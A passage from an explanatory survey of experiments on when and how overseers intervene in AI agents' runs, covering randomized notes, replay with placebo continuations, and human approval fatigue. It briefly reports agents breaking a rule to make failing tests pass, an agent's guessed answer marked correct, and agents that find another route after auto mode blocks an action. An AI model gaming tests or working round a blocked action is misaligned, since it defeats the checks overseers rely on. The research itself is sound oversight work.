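| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 (2.9 to 15.9) |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 (2.3 to 9.2) |

The difference between agents that were nearly finished and agents that were far from finished is better supported than the difference between the first and last notes. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference by how close agents were to finishing is 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 9. The difference between the first and last notes is 6.1 points, but its interval runs from about −1 to 13, so the data are compatible with no difference.

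The results also don't establish that the approaching deadline makes the agent easier to influence. A run ends when the agent succeeds, reports the problem or commits a detected violation, so only some runs reach a fifth failure. These probably include more of the impossible problems, where breaking the rule is the only way to pass. When later notes are still random, a run that gets a neutral note after its first failure may get as many as four hostile ones afterwards, which narrows the gap between runs that got a neutral first note and runs that got a hostile one. The note after the fifth failure is the last, so no later notes can narrow the gap there.

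The pattern matters more than its cause to an overseer who screens the messages an agent receives. The estimates support concentrating screening on runs where most tests pass but a few keep failing. They come from one small model and one kind of violation, so the overseer would need to check whether the pattern holds for the agent in use.

The age and size of the agents also limit the other two experiments. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that leading models may already have mastered these benchmarks. Stronger agents might benefit less from reviews, or at different moments.

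### Other experiments that vary what happens to an agent

Many randomized studies of agents assign a treatment to the whole run. At the start of each session, Arena, which ranks AI models by how they perform for the public, randomly chooses the model that controls the agent. It then compares outcomes such as whether users marked the task as a success. With 128,244 sessions in one week, it can detect small differences between models. But users decide when to correct the agent, so the randomization doesn't show whether a correction helped or came at the right time.

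Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a necessary piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it in a message at a fixed point in the run, ranging from 10% to 90% of the expected number of actions. They ran every task under every condition instead of randomizing at each decision point, so the state of the run couldn't influence when the message arrived. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves, so the results resemble blip effects with no later intervention.

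The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The data to use (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A rule to follow (software repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

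Telling an agent its goal helped almost as much at 10% of the run as at the start. The success rate dropped to 0.50 when the message came at 30% and to 0.44 when it came at the halfway point. By then, the agent had done much of its work on a wrong assumption. Supplying a missing rule, however, still helped near the end of the run.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but only one of the three cases here, missing data, fits that conclusion. The groups are also small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and agent for each kind of information in the tool-use tasks. The steep early decline for goals is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of a few hundredths is not.

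The same study let three models ask for the missing information at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An overseer who waits for these agents to ask about an unclear goal will usually be too late to help much.

The experiments by Gulati and colleagues and by Sawarni and colleagues both randomize at moments that software can identify without interpreting the run, such as when the agent proposes a tool call or reaches a certain number of actions. A human overseer might prefer to step in when the agent contradicts itself or sounds more confident than it should. To randomize at those moments, researchers would first need a reliable way to detect them, which Sawarni and colleagues leave to future work.

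Agents also vary their actions at random, because a language model usually picks each word by drawing from a set of probabilities. Two runs with identical histories can therefore continue with different actions. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) argues that this works like a small randomized trial of the agent's next action. Among runs with the same history, the draw is unrelated to how hard the task is, so comparing the continuations shows the effect of the action. The comparison requires a record of the agent's complete input and only covers actions that the agent had some chance of taking.

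That argument is about the agent's actions, but it should apply to a model overseer that also samples its decisions at random, as long as the logs contain everything the overseer saw and neither choice was almost certain.

Accurate estimates for single decisions don't guarantee a good rule for intervening throughout a run. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a system that learned to choose interventions by trying each available one at the same point in a run and scoring the results. It became better at picking the right intervention in recorded situations, but letting it intervene continuously lowered the agent's benchmark score. Returning control to the agent after three repeated choices turned the loss into an average gain on both sets of tasks. However, the corrected system triggered more critical errors than the agent did alone.

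## What can be learned by restarting an agent from the same point?

An overseer can sometimes restore a run to an earlier state, continue it once with an intervention and once without, and compare the results, which a doctor can't do with a patient. This method, called *replay*, comes close to revealing both potential outcomes of one run.

### Counting rescues and disruptions

Xiao and colleagues used replay to test a *refresh*, in which the software around an agent queries the environment again and shows the agent what it returns. The agent, Qwen3-14B, did simulated household chores in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each run, the researchers replaced the latest observation with the one from two actions earlier, so the agent was working from out-of-date information. One action later, they split the run into a continuation with a refresh and a continuation without one. The results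 for 93 tasks were:

| | Success with a refresh | Failure with a refresh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a refresh | 59 | 4 (disruptions) | 63 |
| Failure without a refresh | 15 (rescues) | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 19 | 93 |

An experiment that ran only one of the two continuations for each task could estimate the overall success rates, 68% without a refresh and 80% with one. These rates imply 11 more rescues than disruptions, but they are consistent with anything from 11 rescues and no disruptions to 30 rescues and 19 disruptions.

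Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives these limits for any treatment with a yes-or-no outcome. If p₀ is the success rate without the treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the share of cases that the treatment disrupts lies between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

If the success rate is 50% both with and without the treatment, the treatment may have changed nothing, or it may have rescued half the cases and disrupted the other half. More randomized data can't narrow this range unless they include characteristics that help to predict the outcome.

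The separate counts also show how much a more selective rule could gain. Refreshing every run rescued 15 tasks and disrupted 4, for a net gain of 11. A perfect rule would have kept the rescues and avoided the disruptions, so selection could add at most 4 more tasks.

### Why one pair of continuations is not enough

Luck inflates the counts of rescues and disruptions here, as it does in comparisons of whole runs. If an agent in a given state succeeds half the time whatever the overseer does, 25% of pairs will look like rescues and 25% like disruptions.

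Repeating each continuation reduces the problem. In this example, the difference between the two success rates still has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points with five continuations of each kind, but this falls to 10 with 50 of each. Learning whether an intervention helps in one state therefore takes many continuations, while estimating its average effect over many states takes far fewer per state.

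Xiao and colleagues instead had the model always choose the most likely next word, which should make each continuation repeatable. In practice, agents vary even with this setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that one coding agent's success rate ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% across identical runs of a benchmark. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and repeated each three times from the beginning, again without random sampling. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. A complete rerun on the web can vary more than a continuation in a simulated house, but Xiao and colleagues ran only one pair per task, so chance may have affected their counts.

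A second attempt can also succeed even if nobody corrected the original mistake. One task in the study by Luan and colleagues asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never managed to extract the weather records. On a rerun without guidance, they answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

### When a refresh helps

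The effect of an immediate refresh depended on whether the agent's information was out of date. On the 93 tasks, a refresh lowered success by 6.5 points when the information was correct (95% confidence interval −11.8 to −2.2) and raised it by 7.5 points when the information was out of date (−3.2 to 18.3). The interval for the gain includes zero, so there is stronger evidence that the two effects differ, by an estimated 14.0 points (2.2 to 24.7), than that a refresh helps when information is out of date.

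The agent had completed all 93 tasks in an undisturbed run, so when its information was correct there was nothing to rescue. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 13 tasks that the agent had originally failed:

| Agent's information | Rescues | Disruptions | Net effect on 106 tasks, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 (−2.8 to 16.0) |

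With out-of-date information, a refresh reversed the result of 27 tasks, for a net gain of only 7. In a separate set of 100 tasks, the net effect was 0.0 with correct information and +4.0 with out-of-date information. The direction is the same as in the first set, but the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −5 to 14, which includes zero.

The researchers also varied how long the agent worked from the wrong information before the refresh, which is how one can measure whether a correction loses value with delay. On the 93 tasks, the effect with out-of-date information exceeded the effect with correct information by the following amounts:

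| Actions before the refresh | Difference in effect, points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 14.0 |

There is no sign that waiting up to four actions made a refresh less useful. But the interval for the immediate refresh alone is 23 points wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the new information. On 67 tasks, they compared a full refresh with one that made the same query but hid the result from the agent, and with a request to replan without any query.

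| Intervention | Effect with out-of-date information, after four actions | Effect with correct information, immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | +13.4 | −9.0 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | +10.4 | −6.0 |
| Request to replan | +1.5 | −14.9 |

The full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the version with the hidden result rescued eight of those ten. So in most of the rescues, the agent didn't need the information that a refresh is meant to supply. The extra step itself may have moved the agent off a path that was leading to failure. But not every interruption has this effect, since the request to replan also interrupted the agent and helped far less.

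### A rule trained on paired continuations

The pairs can also be used to train an intervention rule. The *Causal Intervention Router* of Xiao and colleagues estimates three probabilities from the history: that the agent has received faulty information (p_err), that it will succeed without a refresh (p₀), and that it will succeed with one (p₁). It then calculates

score = (1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₁).

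The term (1 − p₀)p₁ is large when the agent will probably fail without a refresh but succeed with one. The term p₀(1 − p₁) is large when the agent will probably succeed without a refresh but fail with one. If the two outcomes were independent, these terms would be the probabilities of a rescue and a disruption. The outcomes usually aren't independent, so the researchers treat the terms only as scores.

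Without the factor 2, the score would be p₁ − p₀, the expected benefit. The factor makes the rule more cautious. If p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.7, a refresh should raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, but the score is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the rule doesn't call for one. For that, p₁ would have to be at least 0.75.

The rule checks the run one, two and four actions after the point where a fault may have occurred. It refreshes at most once per run, at the first check where p_err is at least 0.876, the predicted probability of failure is at least 0.052, and the score is not negative. Xiao and colleagues chose these thresholds to give the largest gain in the training data while disrupting no more than 2% of runs with correct information.

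The test of the rule covered 75 new tasks. Each task was run in four versions, with the information correct, one action out of date, two actions out of date, or missing, for 300 runs. The rule raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of 3.0 points (0.7 to 5.7). It refreshed the information in 49 runs, none of which had correct information to begin with. This turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. Nine of the 11 new successes came from runs whose information was two actions out of date.

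Two simpler triggers used only p_err, without predicting whether a refresh would help. They gained 1.7 and 2.0 points. The router beat them by 1.3 points (−0.3 to 3.3) and 1.0 point (−0.7 to 2.7), respectively. Both ranges include zero, so the results don't establish that predicting the benefit works better than just detecting the fault.

The overall gain also depends on how common faults are. The researchers introduced a fault in three quarters of the test runs, and the average gain in those runs was 4.0 points. If only one run in twenty had a fault, the same rule would raise the overall success rate by about 0.2 points.

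Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence for training on benefit in a larger replay study, *Calibration Is Not Control*. They restored ALFWorld runs and tried three options from the same state: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner, and quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for the handover and for each step. They then trained the same kind of predictor on the same features and changed only what it had to predict. Decisions based on its predictions fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 when it predicted failure and 0.09 when it predicted the result of a handover.

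Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, a handover was the best option in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Better calibration of the risk estimate can't help choose between them, because it leaves the order of the states unchanged.

The advantage persisted on 300 new tasks where GPT-5.4 took over from a much smaller agent:

| Rule | Tasks handed over (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
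| Never hand over | 0 | 24 |
| Hand over every task | 100 | 40 |
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48 | 37 |
| Rule trained on paired continuations | 35 | 45 |

Even the best rule scored only 0.02 on average, slightly better than the −0.01 for quitting every task after one step. The gains were also small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was only to ask the same model to check its answer.

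### A placebo for restarted agents

An agent that succeeds after being restarted with an overseer's correction might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. Its agents issue refunds, cancel orders and email customers in the simulated back office of an online shop. Another model proposes a replacement for one of the agent's actions. The software restores the run to just before that action, carries out the replacement, and lets the agent continue alone, five times. For the placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called *causal repair*, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

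In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the email it sent was incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations. With the placebo, one of five continuations succeeded, so each of these models scored +80 points. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, and all five continuations failed. With the placebo at that step, three of five succeeded, so that model scored −60.

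When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The placebo is important because without it, an overseer who changed nothing would appear to rescue more than a quarter of the failures.

The right placebo depends on the intervention. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a "null intervention" that discards the agent's action and has the same agent choose again. This is the better placebo for an overseer who undoes an action and offers advice before the agent retries, because retrying may be enough without the advice. For an overseer who replaces a pending action, the alternative is to let that action run, so the placebo should repeat it.

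### Repairing failures live and afterwards

Canale and Soulis tested models as overseers in two ways. In the *autopsy*, the model saw a complete run, knew it had failed and could replace any action. In live oversight, it saw the run only up to each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and could approve that action or replace it. It could intervene once per run and didn't know how the run would end. To discourage needless interventions, the researchers subtracted five points for each one.

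The live test used 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded:

| Overseer | Average score over 87 runs, after charges | Effect on the 62 failing runs, before charges | Interventions in the 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 |

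The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the charge to 0, 10 or 20 points. The results depend more on the mix of runs, 71% of which were heading for failure. Suppose the true share were 5% and interventions in successful runs changed nothing. GPT-6 Luna would then gain an average of 0.05 × 32.9 = 1.6 points but be charged 5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.32) = 1.8, so not using it would be better. Gemini 3.8 Flash would gain 2.3 points and be charged 0.6.

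GPT-6.1 Sol repaired failures well in the autopsy but came last in live oversight. On the same 62 failing runs, it scored +45.2 in the autopsy and +30.6 live, a difference of 14.5 points (5 to 23). In 90% of its valid autopsies, it chose a step where it could also have intervened live, so its narrower choice of actions in the live test doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation seems to be that it stepped in early. Its live interventions came on average 31% of the way through the run, the earliest of the five models, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it named in its own autopsy. It also used 81% of its interventions to make the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. After intervening, it could not step in again, and the agent could still make the mistake.

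Early corrections can still work when the overseer already knows what the agent will get wrong. In the autopsies, corrections in the first quarter of a run scored +47 on average, compared with +27 in the third quarter. The gap may also be specific to this model, since the other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

### What has to be restored

Replay works only if the agent's surroundings can return to their earlier state. In the simulated back office, the software repeats every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each observation matches the original exactly. Real systems are harder to restore. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), some coding agents undo their file edits but leave running programs as they were, so the files and programs no longer match. *DeltaBox* restores files and program memory together within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) can save,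 restore and copy the local and remote parts of an agent's environment.

When the outside world can't be restored to an earlier state, software can return recorded answers instead. Luan and colleagues did this for every model and tool call up to the chosen step, then let the system continue live. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they restarted the task from the beginning. Events after the chosen step can still differ from the original run. In one case, a web service that had originally answered normally rejected the request during replay because it had received too many. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on such comparisons. An email to a real customer involves all three, since nobody can unsend it or restore what the customer knew before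 reading it.

### Replay compared with randomization

Replaying from a chosen decision point is usually more precise than comparing separate groups of tasks, because both continuations share the same task and history. In the table of 93 tasks, the 11.8-point gain has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With two separate groups of 93 tasks and the same success rates, the standard error would be 6.4 points. Each group would need about twice as many tasks to match the paired design, or roughly 370 in total instead of 93. Replay also requires computing the shared part of each run only once.

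Randomization covers more decision points than replay for the same effort. A run in the simulated back office has 17 irreversible actions on average. Testing a correction at every one, with five corrected continuations and five placebo continuations each, would take 170 continuations. Flipping a coin at each decision point to decide whether to make the correction provides some information about all of them in one run, and it also works where nobody can restore the environment. *ReplayRCA* took 6,258 continuations and 66,074 language model calls in total. Replay for training can take less computation. Zhang and colleagues found that continuing a run both ways took about 2.1 times as long as continuing it once, and that a quarter of the extra continuations, chosen where predictions were most uncertain, retained 92% of the gain.

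Most of these replay experiments allow no further intervention after the first, so they estimate blip effects under a rule of never intervening again. A reviewer who stays for the rest of the run may have a different effect. Replay could measure that effect too, if both continuations followed the same intervention rule after the restart.

Researchers also have to decide which runs to restart. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most 20% of placebo continuations from the first irreversible action, and a successful run only if it succeeded in at least 80%. Of 143 candidates, 103 met these conditions. This selection makes the effect of a correction easier to see, but it excludes runs with uncertain outcomes. The successful runs they kept were also hard to disrupt, so the finding that needless interventions did almost no damage may not apply to ordinary successful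 runs.

Failures that recur consistently become scarce as agents improve. Canale and Soulis made 210 attempts with Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed about 92% of the tasks. Only three failures recurred when the agent tried the task again, and each of those three runs succeeded in at least 60% of its placebo continuations, so none could serve as a test case.

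## What does frequent intervention do to the overseer?

In most of the experiments above, the reviewer was a language model, which can read its hundredth request as carefully as its first. A person usually can't, and when an agent keeps asking for permission, people start to approve requests without reading them closely, which developers call *approval fatigue*. This is part of the *burden* of oversight, meaning the attention, delay and money that interventions add up to, and any weakening of the response to later ones. With agents, the burden falls mainly on the overseer who makes each decision, whereas in the phone-app trials it fell on the participants who received the suggestions.

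### One dangerous command among routine requests

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

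They blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Unlike the comparison of production sessions described earlier, this one gave both kinds of overseer identical commands. The published counts imply the following overlap:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
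| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, which raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth more often, so the later group may have been less careful from the start. Planting the command at a randomly chosen request, in sessions of equal length, would rule out this explanation. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how the position was chosen. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because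 testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, so 13.6% could be too low for real projects. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The experiment also counted only missed dangers, not needless refusals, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own employees.

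### Commands and plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action. A careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show inattention. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, and it arrives before the work starts, when the user is already thinking about the task. It also gives the user more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

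Too many approval requests can lead users to switch approvals off, which can leave an agent with no human oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with permission checks turned off. Even when users do review a command, it can be hard to judge however carefully they read it. In 31 of the reports, the approval request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

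A request can instead describe the action in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or block every action after seeing such a description, which included the data, recipient or amount involved. They blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. Their decisions varied greatly by action, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post about the trip.

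These participants answered only 18 questions, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to block, so their success rate isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%. Every group saw the same descriptions, so the study can't show how much the wording helped, but it does show that asking less often isn't enough by itself. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9%, no better than the people who answered all 18.

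A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and answered 10.9 questions on average. Yet the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already, but the study didn't test this. Yan also assigned some members of this group after random assignment had ended.

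### Asking about ten actions instead of a hundred

Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation of what fewer questions could achieve. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and the overseer catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 questions and 5% after that. If the overseer has to approve every action and the danger is spread evenly over the session, the share caught is

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11%.

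Now suppose software picks out the ten riskiest actions, which contain 90% of the danger, and asks only about those. The overseer never gets past the tenth question, so the share caught is

0.9 × 17% = 15.3%.

Asking about a tenth as many actions catches more danger, even though a tenth of the danger now runs without a question. This assumes that the testers' rates apply to this overseer, that those rates depend only on how many questions came before, and that the software can find the ten actions that contain the other 90% of the danger. If those ten contained less than about 65%, asking about everything would catch more.

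The calculation doesn't show that ten is the best number. If the remaining danger is spread evenly over the other 90 actions, asking about the riskiest 50 would catch 16.1%, less than one percentage point more than asking about ten.

Either way, more than four in five dangerous actions get through, so asking better questions could matter more than asking fewer. If plain descriptions let the overseer catch 60% of the danger in the ten chosen actions, about the rate in Yan's study, the overseer would catch 54% of the danger overall.

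*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes at first, then became less reliable with each further request. When the decline began after 25 requests, the best policy was to send 64% of actions to the reviewer, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of measuring it, and notes that the result follows from that assumption. A study of real reviewers would have to establish where the decline begins.

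### Alarm fatigue and vigilance

Hospital staff had this problem long before overseers of AI agents did. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, covers 48 studies of alerts and classes the effects as mainly negative in 30. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured the effect in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders was associated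 with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of acceptance.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how they responded to reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. The problem therefore seems to be receiving many reminders at once, especially repeated ones, more than long exposure to them. These comparisons between clinicians weren't randomized, and clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders. For agents, the finding suggests removing repeated approval requests first, for example by letting one approval of a narrow, harmless command cover the rest of the session.

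Psychologists have studied a related decline in people who watch for rare signals. In experiments published from 1948 onwards, Norman Mackworth found that people detected fewer brief targets after about half an hour on watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect, which suggests that telling users to check an agent's work carefully is unlikely to help on its own.

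People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to people becoming less willing to report a target, not to their losing the ability to recognise one.

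This is another argument for asking only about the riskiest actions. If one action in 100 is dangerous and the overseer is asked about all 100, 1% of the questions concern real danger. Asking only about the ten that seem riskiest raises that share to 9%, if those ten include the dangerous action 90% of the time. The overseer might then catch more than the 17% assumed above, although nobody has tested this with agents.

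Planting known targets can also help. Airport security staff see fake weapons projected into X-ray images of real bags, and get feedback when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes, and found that planted targets with feedback improved detection of the real ones. The benefit was greatest for real targets that resembled the planted ones. An overseer who practised on planted file deletions might therefore be no better at noticing an agent that sends private data to the wrong address.

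### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it requires?

A tired reviewer can take a break, but a lasting loss of skill would be harder to reverse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and argue that current agent systems cause such a loss.

Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failures that still need a person. A developer who lets an agent write the code gradually becomes less familiar with it, but must still judge whether the agent's next change is safe. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct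 if it passed its tests. They also cite an observational study of doctors whose skill at colonoscopy may have declined after they began using AI, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

They add that the loss could reinforce itself. If developers train or evaluate agents using people's approvals, tired overseers will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reach a compatible conclusion from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

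The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting skill loss. Most of the studies behind the skill argument concern people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent for months and then became worse at catching its errors. Nobody has yet observed the whole predicted feedback loop. Some usage data point the other way. The Decoder reports that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with about 5% for new users, although they also let it run without approvals more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show whether those interruptions come at the right moments.

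Companies that sell coding agents respond to approval fatigue by letting software handle routine checks. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify the automatic reviewer in the coding tool Cursor by arguing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. The tester experiment supports this for obviously dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks wherever no judgement is needed, and suggest grouping related actions so that people can review them together.

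They think better tools are not enough, because a person who no longer makes routine decisions gets less practice for the difficult ones. They therefore want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, plant errors to test them, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They acknowledge that tracking how long someone takes over each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that force them to think harder.

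The effect on the overseer depends largely on which actions they still review. Someone who reviews only the actions an automatic check has allowed will see danger even less often than before, and people are most likely to miss danger when it is rare. Someone who reviews the actions the check has flagged will see danger more often and get some practice at judging it. Auto mode mostly gives the user neither kind of review, because it sends a blocked action back to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed without asking the user.

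## How can a rule limit how often it intervenes?

People review less carefully when they get too many requests, so a review that looks worthwhile by itself may make later ones less effective. An intervention rule can take this burden into account in four ways:

- A *fixed charge* subtracts the same amount for every intervention, like the five points in *ReplayRCA*.
- A *cap* limits the total number of interventions in a run.
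- A *minimum spacing* requires a certain number of actions, or a certain time, between one intervention and the next.
- A *state variable* keeps a running record of recent interventions, so the rule can demand a larger benefit when there have been many.

A fixed penalty per review is the same for the hundredth review as for the first. A minimum spacing depends on recent reviews but not on what the agent is about to do. If the rule requires five actions between reviews, reviewing a harmless lookup means the next five actions can't be reviewed, even if one of them deletes a database.

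### A cap works like a price

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a run, and reviewing an action changes the chance of success by the following amounts (all invented):

| Action | Number in the run | Effect of each review, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write, which changes a record | 10 | +0.6 |
| Lookup of a single record | 30 | +0.2 |
| Search | 60 | −0.05 |

If the effects are additive, reviewing everything gains 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 points. Reviewing everything except the searches gains 12. With a cap of 20 reviews, the best choice is to review all ten writes and ten of the lookups, which gains 6 + 2 = 8 points.

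One more review would add another 0.2 points, so 0.2 is the *implied price* of a review under this cap. An overseer with no cap who subtracted 0.2 points for each review would also review every write and no searches. Reviewing a lookup would add 0.2 points and subtract 0.2, so reviewing ten lookups would be as good as reviewing none or all 30. An overseer who subtracted 0.3 points for each review would review only the writes.

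In general, let bᵢ be the benefit of reviewing action i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the overseer reviews it and 0 otherwise. A cap of K means choosing the reviews that maximize

Σ aᵢbᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢ ≤ K.

A price of λ means maximizing

Σ aᵢ(bᵢ − λ).

For every cap, there is a price at which the best choice under the cap is also a best choice under the price:

| Cap | Best reviews | Gain, points | Implied price |
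|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 writes | 6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 20 | 10 writes, 10 lookups | 8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 10 writes, 30 lookups | 12 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 writes, 30 lookups | 12 | 0 |

A cap is too high if the last review it allows gains too little to justify the reviewer's time. Suppose a review takes a minute and the last one allowed under a cap of 20 gains 0.2 points. If the organisation wouldn't spend a minute for that gain, the cap should be lower.

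During a run, however, it's harder to convert between a cap and a minimum gain per review, because the overseer doesn't know which actions are still to come. If the agent starts with its lookups and the overseer reviews every action where a review helps, the first 20 lookups use up the cap and gain only 4 points. Requiring a gain of more than 0.3 points per review saves the reviews for the writes, without any forecast of later actions. But this minimum doesn't guarantee a limit on the number of reviews, since a run with 50 writes would get 50 reviews.

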